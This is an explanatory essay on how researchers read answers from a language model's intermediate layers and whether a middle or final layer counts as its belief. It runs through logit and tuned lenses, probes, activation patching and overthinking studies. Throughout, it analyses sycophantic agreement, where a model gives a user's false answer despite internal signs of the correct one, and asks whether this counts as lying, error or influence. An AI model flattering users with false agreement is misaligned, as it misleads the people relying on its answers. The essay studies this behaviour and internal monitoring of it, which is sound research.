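# Which layer's representation counts as a language model's belief when layers disagree

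## When a model's layers give different answers

A large language model writes a reply by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Each computation runs through a stack of layers, and researchers can decode a provisional answer from a layer partway up the stack. Sometimes the provisional answer differs from the final one, which makes it harder to tell whether the model is honest. We usually judge honesty by comparing what a speaker asserts with what the speaker believes, but when layers disagree, more than one answer could count as the model's belief.

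A language model may answer "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, then switch to "Sydney" when the user asks again and adds "I believe it is Sydney". Researchers call this sycophantic agreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses this example to set out two possible explanations. Under "blind agreement", the model has learned to please and does not distinguish a user's correct beliefs from incorrect ones. Under "registered-but-overridden", the model detects the error with the same mechanism it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so the reply alone cannot show which is correct.

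### What happens in one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the text through the model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through the layers, one vector per token position. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

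Every layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: at a given position, each head weighs the current and earlier positions and copies a mixture of what it finds there. Then a feed-forward block, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole architecture from this angle, with the running vector at each position as a "residual stream" that every component reads from and writes to. For one position, leaving out some rescaling, layer *l* computes:

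vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the representation it receives rather than replacing it. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, or outweigh it by adding more of something else.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. In the Canberra case, the user's word "Sydney" is at an earlier position. It can change the answer only if attention heads carry information about it to the last position, either directly or through positions in between.

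After the final layer comes the decoding step. The model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write it as

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L)

where h_L is the last layer's vector at the last position, LayerNorm is the rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The software running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities.

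Only the last layer's vector at the last token enters that formula. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) write in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model must somehow move everything relevant to the next token into that vector. The vector is a sum that includes whatever a middle layer adds at the last position, and later layers can build on that contribution, outweigh it, cancel it or leave it alone.

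One pass also yields just one token. To write a sentence, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Experimenters therefore design prompts that the model can answer in one token. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a model two versions of a multiple-choice question, one plain and one in which the user names a wrong option. Both end with a half-finished reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter of the answer and the model makes its choice in a single pass. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) do much the same by telling the model to respond only with a capital letter.

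In a longer reply, the model runs again with "Sydney" appended, and attention heads at the new position can still use the middle-layer vectors from earlier positions. Any information in those vectors that favoured Canberra is therefore still available, and could in principle lead the model to correct itself a sentence later. The last layer's vector at an earlier position isn't used again, because there is no layer above it.

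### An invented trace

The made-up numbers below describe a 32-layer model whose prompt contains the user's "I believe it is Sydney" and ends with the start of a reply, "The capital of Australia is". For simplicity, each city is a single token and the rest of the vocabulary is left out. Each row shows the result of applying the model's final decoding step to the vector at the last position after a given layer, a technique called the logit lens.

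| Layer | Logit: Canberra | Logit: Sydney | Logit: Melbourne | Probability: Canberra | Probability: Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 26 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the computation stopped at layer 20, the model would output "Canberra", but it continues to layer 32 and the model outputs "Sydney". This pattern is a late override, in which later layers replace a correct answer that is readable at a middle layer.

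In this trace, Canberra's logit rises from 4.0 to 5.0 without ever falling, but its probability collapses because the later layers add more to Sydney's logit. This kind of override therefore doesn't require any layer to delete the right answer. Conflict between components is also normal. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final logits are a sum with a separate term for each attention head and feed-forward block, so one head can raise Canberra's logit while another raises Sydney's in the same pass.

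If Canberra instead stayed at 1.0 at every layer while Sydney climbed from 1.0 to 8.0, the output would again be "Sydney", but Canberra would not be ahead at any layer. That would be redirected retrieval, in which the prompt steers the model to fetch the wrong answer and the model never fetches the right one. The same model still answers "Canberra" when asked the plain question.

A high score for "Canberra" at layer 20 is a leaning towards that next word. A model might have this leaning without internally marking the user's sentence as false, or the mark without the leaning. Researchers look for the mark with a different tool, a probe, which is a small classifier that they train on the model's internal vectors.

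### Truthfulness, honesty and knowledge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the speaker believes to be correct. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes the same distinction, comparing a model's output with the facts to judge truthfulness and with the model's internal beliefs to judge honesty. A model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital and said so would be honest but not truthful. If it believed this but answered "Canberra" because the user seemed to want that answer, it would be dishonest, and truthful only by luck.

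*Truthful AI* (2021) uses a third term, "undeluded", for a system that believes only what is true. A system that is both honest, stating only what it believes, and undeluded is also truthful, stating only what is true. So when a system states something false, either it doesn't believe the statement or its belief is false. Friedl and colleagues add that a system can always be honest, even with limited information, but that truthfulness may be too much to ask of a system that doesn't know everything about its environment.

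A model's assertion is easy to define as the text it outputs as its answer. Belief is harder to define, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a mechanism by which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false and uses that tag when working out what to output. Knowledge is harder still in theory, and Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no universally accepted account of it, but experimenters use a working test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer under a neutral prompt. By this test, the model in the Canberra case knows the capital of Australia. But the test uses a different run from the one that ended in "Sydney", so it doesn't show what the model believed in that run.

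Some researchers assume that a model's belief stays the same across prompts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions and compares that belief with what the model states under pressure. The method includes checks that the belief is consistent, but it still applies a belief measured under one prompt to another. If a user's remark can change what the model believes, a mismatch between the two answers may reflect a changed belief rather than dishonesty.

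### It lies, it errs, or it is influenced

Three verdicts on the "Sydney" reply suggest themselves, and each needs the belief to be in a particular place.

*It lies.* This description requires the model to believe Canberra while it outputs "Sydney". On the invented trace, that means treating the vector at layer 20 as the belief and the layers above it as the means of expressing an answer. Halawi and colleagues start from a similar conjecture about prompts that contain false examples, that the model "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. Pandey's registered-but-overridden account has the same structure. He argues that if an internal signal that something is wrong already exists, developers could monitor it or intervene on it, but otherwise only better training will help. Even if the model has the belief, most definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, and a table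 of layer scores contains no evidence of one.

On the error verdict, the model believes the false answer, Sydney, and layer 20 was only an intermediate step. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, which is stating something "believed" to be false, from incompetence, which is stating something false that the system assesses to be true. But if the belief is whatever the last layer scores highest, a model that always outputs its top-scoring token can never be dishonest, even when it is instructed to lie. Anyone who holds that the last layer carries the belief therefore needs a better reason than the layer's position.

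*It is influenced.* On this view, the model's belief was Canberra without the user's remark and became Sydney with it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for treating deference to a user's false claim as a case of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model, like any reasonable agent, revises its answers in light of new information, here from the prompt. They think the model's mistake is giving the remark too much weight, since a bare "I believe it is Sydney" is poor evidence and should not outweigh what the model has learned about Australia. They would judge the revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turned out to be correct. So the belief is whatever answer the model reaches after weighing the whole prompt. A middle layer that favours Canberra could then be the starting point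 of the revision, and the last layer its result. Giving testimony too much weight is still a mistake, so the influence verdict overlaps with the error verdict. The two differ over whether the model went wrong in weighing the user's remark or in recalling the capital.

Whether an answer counts as honest can depend on which layer is taken as the model's belief. Friedl and colleagues formally define an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes. Suppose the invented probabilities are the model's degrees of belief, which is a generous reading because they are probabilities of a next word. "Sydney" is then dishonest if layer 20 is the agent's model of the world, but honest if layer 32 is. The definition assumes a single subjective model and gives no rule for choosing between two.

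*Truthful AI* describes a similar difficulty for organisations. If a company's spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false, the company may have lied even though she has not. The paper raises this worry about future networks of AI systems without clear boundaries between them, but a single model whose layers disagree raises the same question of which part is the speaker.

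It may also be that no part of the model holds a belief. Some sceptics deny that language models believe anything, because they only predict sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains as a by-product. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This argument leaves belief possible but doesn't establish it, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that deserves the name. Shapira and colleagues concede that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says, so they look for behavioural evidence instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined"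 when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

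## How an answer is read from a middle layer

The invented trace of the Canberra question used the logit lens, the simplest of four methods for examining middle layers. The others are the tuned lens, the linear probe and activation patching. Both lenses produce a next-token prediction for a layer, a probe classifies a property such as whether a statement is true, and patching measures how much a vector affects the output.

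### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's decoding step early, to the vector after some layer *l*:

logits at layer *l* = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

This formula is the same as the one for the model's real output, except that h_l replaces h_L. Softmax again turns the logits into probabilities. The method needs no training, because the model already contains W_U and the rescaling. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published it in 2020.

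Suppose the lens gives "Canberra" a logit of 1.2 at some layer and "Sydney" 0.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 about 1.22, Canberra's share of their combined probability is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73, and Sydney's is about 0.27. The shares depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same shares.

Experimenters often leave out the rest of the vocabulary in this way. Chen and colleagues apply softmax to the four answer letters only, so a layer with no preference gives each letter 0.25. This makes faint preferences visible, but it can mislead. If a third word had a logit of 6 at the same layer, Canberra's probability among the three would be below 0.01, and the 0.73 would describe a preference between two very unlikely words.

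A positive result supports the claim that the model would have favoured this token if the later layers had added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this condition explicit. The model computes its real logits from h_l plus the sum of everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add something large on average, the lens gives the decoding step a kind of vector it never receives in normal operation, and the result can be nonsense.

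On the passage that Belrose and colleagues show for GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-scoring token was often just the input token at that position.

Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased towards some tokens and against others. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the final layer's averages. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

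Belrose and colleagues conclude that one cannot read the sequence of logit-lens predictions as a belief updating on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict, because the observer could profit by betting on the movement, and a biased lens makes the movement predictable. If the probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.84 to 0.05 between layer 20 and the output, part of the drop could come from a lens that underrates "Sydney" at layer 20 whatever the question. Halawi and colleagues correct for this kind of bias in two-way tasks by counting the correct label as chosen when its probability exceeds its own median over the dataset, which cancels any constant bias towards one label.

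### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own solution is to correct the vector before decoding it:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own matrix A_l and constant vector b_l. b_l approximates what the later layers add on average. A_l converts the layer's vector to the coordinates that the decoding step uses, since a network may store the same feature along different directions at different depths.

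Researchers keep the model unchanged, run ordinary text through it, and adjust the lens's parameters A_l and b_l until the distribution decoded at layer *l* is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final output distribution. Training fits the lens to that output whether or not it is correct, so it doesn't reward the lens for supplying facts that the model lacks.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions fitted real text better in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on features the model itself uses. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, erased the same directions from the model's own vectors, and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of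 0.89, and no direction strongly influenced the lens while leaving the model unaffected.

A positive result here means that a simple correction to this layer's vector is enough to predict the model's output. That is useful for forecasting, but less suited to finding out what a layer held before the output changed. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) chose the logit lens for this reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, where they tested whether a model passes through English when answering in another language. A lens trained to predict the non-English answer would "optimize away" the signal.

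An overridden answer could disappear in the same way. If later layers routinely replaced "Canberra" with "Sydney" on the tuned lens's training text, the lens could learn the replacement and display "Sydney" at layer 20. Researchers train tuned lenses on general text, where this pattern should be rare, and Belrose and colleagues did detect overridden answers with one on prompts containing false examples. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained their tuned lenses on a general text collection in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, a study of deference to users. They preferred the tuned lens because middle-layer features often lie in different subspaces from the final layer's.

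The tuned lens doesn't improve on the logit lens for every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the two on language models that receive images as a series of "visual tokens". The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder, but did worse than the logit lens in the other three.

### Linear probes and control tasks

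A linear probe dispenses with the vocabulary. Researchers collect the layer-*l* vectors for many labelled inputs, for example statements marked true or false, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that

w · h_l + b

is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. They then test the fitted probe on statements it has not met. The weight vector *w* gives a candidate truth direction, a line in the space of internal vectors along which true and false statements separate. High accuracy shows that someone can recover the label from the vector. It doesn't show that the model ever does.

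A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising its training data or by using something that merely correlates with the label, because a vector holds thousands of numbers and so gives the probe thousands of adjustable weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word.

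| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on random tags "selectivity". The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

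The choice of measure can also change which layer scores higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make each word easier to identify, which helps the probe memorise. A researcher who located a model's belief at the layer with the best probe accuracy could therefore be picking a layer because its words are easy to identify.

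Besides word identity, a probe may also exploit a vector's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal vectors from a chain of written reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

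*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted other evidence. A new probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and treats a low value as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe has used.

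A probe can pass such a check even if the model doesn't use the information the probe recovers. For instance, a vector might encode the length of the prompt, and a well-controlled probe could recover that length even if it had no effect on which city the model named. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its answer changes.

### Activation patching

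Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. Adapted to the Canberra case, they are:

1. Run the plain question and store the internal vectors (the clean run).
2. Run the question with the user's "I believe it is Sydney" added, and record the logits (the corrupted run).
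3. Repeat the second run, but at one chosen place overwrite the vector with the stored one from the plain question (the patched run).

Suppose the three runs give these invented final logits:

| Run | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra minus Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: plain question | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted: with the user's remark | 5.0 | 8.0 | −3.0 |
| Patched: with the remark, but the plain run's layer-20 vector | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

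The normalised logit difference expresses the effect as a fraction of the distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the plain run's preference, and 1 means it restored all of it. Here the patch restored half, which is enough to rank Canberra first again.

When researchers patch the whole vector at the last position, layer by layer, the informative result is the depth at which the value rises, since its endpoints are roughly known in advance. The value is about 0 before the first layer, because both prompts end in the same token, and must be 1 after the final layer, because the output depends on nothing else. A value below 1 between those points is ambiguous. A patch at layer 20 leaves the earlier positions unchanged, so attention heads in layer 21 and above can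 still copy "Sydney" from the user's remark. This copying may lower the value even if the patched vector contained everything needed for "Canberra".

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the clean vector is *necessary* to maintain it. If a component needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring A alone works, and corrupting A alone does no harm. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when researchers disable the head that normally does the job, and cite a study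 in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling a component can therefore make it look less important than it is.

In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and see what the model then gets wrong. This is less precise than patching because a single vector encodes many things at once. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", the vectors encode the landmark, but also that the sentence is in English and that it states a location. Zeroing them could disrupt any of these. Patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest constant.

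A positive patching result identifies only the vectors that handle the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching finds the components whose activity depends on which leader is named, and misses any that represent only that the answer should be a country. Patching between the plain Canberra question and the version with the remark would show where the remark takes effect, but not necessarily where the model stores what it has learned about Australia, since both runs may use that knowledge in the same way.

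Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual questions. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, but the peak was barely noticeable when they swapped the subject for a similar one. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never normally enter, so they recommend swapping words. They also recommend measuring logit differences instead of probabilities, because measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

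### Whether logit-lens accuracy says more than probe accuracy

Halawi and colleagues rely heavily on the logit lens and defend choosing it over probing. High probe accuracy shows only that the correct answer can be recovered from a layer, which they call a low bar, citing Hewitt and Liang. For the logit lens to be accurate, the layer must encode correct answers along a direction the model itself later decodes from. They argue that high logit-lens accuracy implies high probe accuracy, but not the reverse.

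Much of this stands up. The lens prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" exactly when

(u_Canberra − u_Sydney) · LayerNorm(h_l) > 0

where u_Canberra and u_Sydney are the rows of W_U for the two words. Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear probe, but one whose weights come from the model. Because nobody fits the weights to the labels, the lens can't memorise a control task and should score around chance on random tags. A probe with enough training data, on the other hand, could learn the lens's weights, so whatever the lens can read, the probe should be able to read as well.

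The lens reads a middle layer along a direction that the model decodes only after its last layer. The layers in between can ignore or cancel the component along that direction, and the direction may have a different role at a middle layer such as layer 20. Accuracy at a middle layer therefore can't show that the rest of the model uses what the lens has read, and an intervention is needed to show that.

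Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They took the vector from a run in which a model was judging sentiment as "positive" or "negative", and patched it into the same layer of a run in which the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still replied with one of A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it replied "positive" or "negative" instead. They used the lens to estimate where this change should occur, taking the first layer at which all the valid options filled the top ranks. The estimate matched the patching result in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, also ranked near the top. So lens readings can predict what an intervention will do, but this has to be checked for each model. The test also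 concerned which set of options the model was choosing from, which is an easier question than which option was right.

A correct answer from the logit lens is better evidence than one from a probe, but Halawi and colleagues' argument covers only high scores. A low logit-lens score is weak evidence that a layer lacks the answer, because information can be present in a form that the decoding step doesn't turn into the right word. GPT-Neo-2.7B is an extreme example, and Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion affects the last position several layers before a preference appears in the logit lens. A probe might detect such information where the lens shows nothing.

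### Layers disagree in ordinary, truthful answers

Suppose, then, that the reading is sound and a middle layer really does favour a different token from the output. How unusual is that?

Gupta and colleagues gave four models passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points and applied the tuned lens at every layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, but only about a third of the model's final predictions came from that group. By the final layer, the model had replaced nearly 80% of those common-token predictions. When a rare token ranked first at the first layer, the model replaced it almost every time. They call this process "guess-then-refine". They argue that a common token is the best guess in the early layers, which have not yet gathered much context or reached the facts stored in the middle layers.

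The "guess" could come partly from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens that minimises its training error will output the average distribution of tokens when a vector contains no useful information, and common words rank highest in that distribution. The plain logit lens shows the reverse pattern, with rare tokens ranked highest in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure at those depths. To test the tuned lens for bias, they retrained it after reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, which counts against the lens being the source. Whether the guess comes from the lens or the model, it is not a considered belief in the first layer that the next word is "the".

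Correct factual answers also appear late. For prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", Gupta and colleagues tracked only the answers the model got right. One-token answers first appeared around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of three-token answers like "New York City" appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, because each token makes the next easier to predict. A reading at layer 12 would miss the start of a correct answer the model was about to give.

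Multiple-choice questions need special care because so many experiments use them. Gupta and colleagues found that models rank the valid options at the top within the first half of their layers, then choose between them. While choosing, Pythia-6.9B kept changing its leading option, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions it defaulted to "positive", on average until the last layer. When the right answer is A or "positive", such a default will look like early knowledge. Feng and colleagues' results on neutral prompts are also consistent with models choosing in the later layers. In Qwen2.5, the logit difference between the answer the model would give and the one a user might push for stays near zero through the early and middle layers, then rises steeply.

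Sometimes layers disagree about the word but agree on its meaning. Wendler and colleagues prompted Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English, to translate French words into Chinese. For "fleur", the final layer correctly favoured 花, while the middle layers decoded to the English "flower". Across many such words, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word became the more likely one in roughly the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that is closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so a lens that must output *some* word outputs an English one. They doubt that the model first translates into English. On this reading, the top token at a middle layer may be only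 the nearest available label for a concept rather than a candidate answer.

A mismatch between layers also doesn't show which layer is more accurate. *DoLa* (2023) treats later layers as the better source, on the premise that factual knowledge enters the prediction late. It proposes to make models more factual by comparing an earlier layer's next-token probabilities with the final layer's and favouring tokens whose probability has grown. In the invented Canberra trace, Sydney's probability grows more than eightfold between layer 20 and the output while Canberra's falls sharply, so this method would favour the wrong answer even more strongly. A method that trusted layer 20 would get Canberra right, but it would fail on every question where the fact doesn't enter the prediction until layer 25.

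Halawi and colleagues' results on prompts with *correct* examples are also inconclusive. They report that stopping partway improved accuracy on most datasets, but zeroing the late layers barely changed average accuracy over 14 tasks. It went from 65.5% to 64.0% in GPT-J, from 54.2% to 53.7% in GPT2-XL and from 61.7% to 62.2% in GPT-NeoX.

Disagreement between layers is therefore not by itself a sign that anything is hidden. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the first layer's top token differed from the output would go off on most of Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, where there was nothing to conceal. Monitoring a later layer would give fewer false alarms, but a monitor at layer 26 would still go off when a correct answer emerged at layer 27. To learn more, researchers also have to compare prompts, asking the same question with and without something that favours a wrong answer.

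## False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023, using worked examples in the prompt instead of a user's opinion. Their experiment provides much of the evidence that a language model can have the right answer partway through its layers and then lose it.

### Two versions of every prompt

Halawi and colleagues tested models on text classification. A typical prompt lists film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with a new review for the model to label. They compared prompts whose example labels were all correct with prompts whose labels were all wrong in a consistent way. In the second kind, which they call the permuted labels setting, they shifted each class's label to another class. With four news topics, every business story might be labeled "Sci/Tech", every technology story "World", every world story "Sports" and every sports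 story "Business".

The experiments used 14 datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic and whether one sentence follows from another, plus a toy task about sorting objects. Prompts contained up to 40 examples, or 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts shorter prompts. The 11 models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four sizes of Pythia, Llama2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of the first three. All date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has 20 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current models.

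The accuracies are calibrated, with the median probability as the threshold in two-way tasks. In a four-way task, the correct label counts as chosen when its probability is in the top quarter of the probabilities it receives across the dataset.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with an even mixture of correct and permuted labels. To test whether the permuted labels had merely confused the model, Halawi and colleagues took the nine datasets with more than two labels and counted how often GPT-J chose the specific wrong label assigned by the permutation. This rate had doubled by 40 examples, which means that the model was picking up the pattern in the examples.

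### Where the accuracies diverge

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same under correct and permuted labels. Beyond some depth, it kept rising under correct labels but fell under permuted ones.

They call this depth the critical layer and locate it at the point where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama2-7B.

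The early agreement between the two kinds of prompt is less informative than it looks, because in the earliest layers the lens gave little probability to any of the possible answers, which left little room for a difference. Halawi and colleagues also tracked the total probability the lens gave to the label words, and the gap between the prompts opened as that probability rose.

After the critical layer, decoding the answer early was often more accurate than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking". For GPT-J, the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset, and for Llama2-7B, the answer at layer 19 was more accurate on all 14. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find overthinking in other models, including BLOOM-560M, so the result doesn't depend on the logit lens alone.

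To find out which components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues zeroed different parts of the late layers, starting after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. These are the average accuracies under permuted labels, in per cent, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late feed-forward blocks |
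|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads had almost as much effect as removing the entire late layers, and removing the feed-forward blocks had almost no effect.

But GPT-J improves the most of the three models. GPT2-XL improves by 2.7 points, and GPT-NeoX, the largest, by 0.9, which is less than the standard error. A different cut might have done better. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX decoded at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks (the 16 include toy tasks). They say that model size doesn't seem to affect overthinking. That may be true of whether overthinking occurs, but the table gives no reason to expect GPT-J's ten-point improvement in other models.

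### False induction heads

Earlier researchers had identified induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text so far contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes it more likely to come next. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads do this for items of the same class as well as for repeated text. If the new item were a vegetable, such a head would attend to the labels of earlier vegetables and make those labels more likely, even though they were wrong.

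A false induction head, in their definition, has three properties. It is label-attending, meaning it concentrates its attention on the labels in the examples. It is class-sensitive, meaning it favors the labels that followed inputs of the same class as the new input. And it is label-promoting, meaning it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

They measured the first two properties together with a prefix-matching score. For a head *h*, a new input *x* and examples (x_i, y_i), the score is

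PM(h) = Σ Att_h(x, y_i) over examples with the same class as x − 1/(K − 1) · Σ Att_h(x, y_i) over examples with a different class

where Att_h(x, y_i) is the attention that the head pays to the label y_i when the model is about to label *x*, and K is the number of possible labels. Dividing by K − 1 averages the second sum over the other classes.

In the toy task, the labels are "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", so K = 3. Suppose the new input is "beet" and the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on those three "sport" labels, and 0.2 on the labels of all other examples, scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each class's labels scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0, because it attends to all classes equally.

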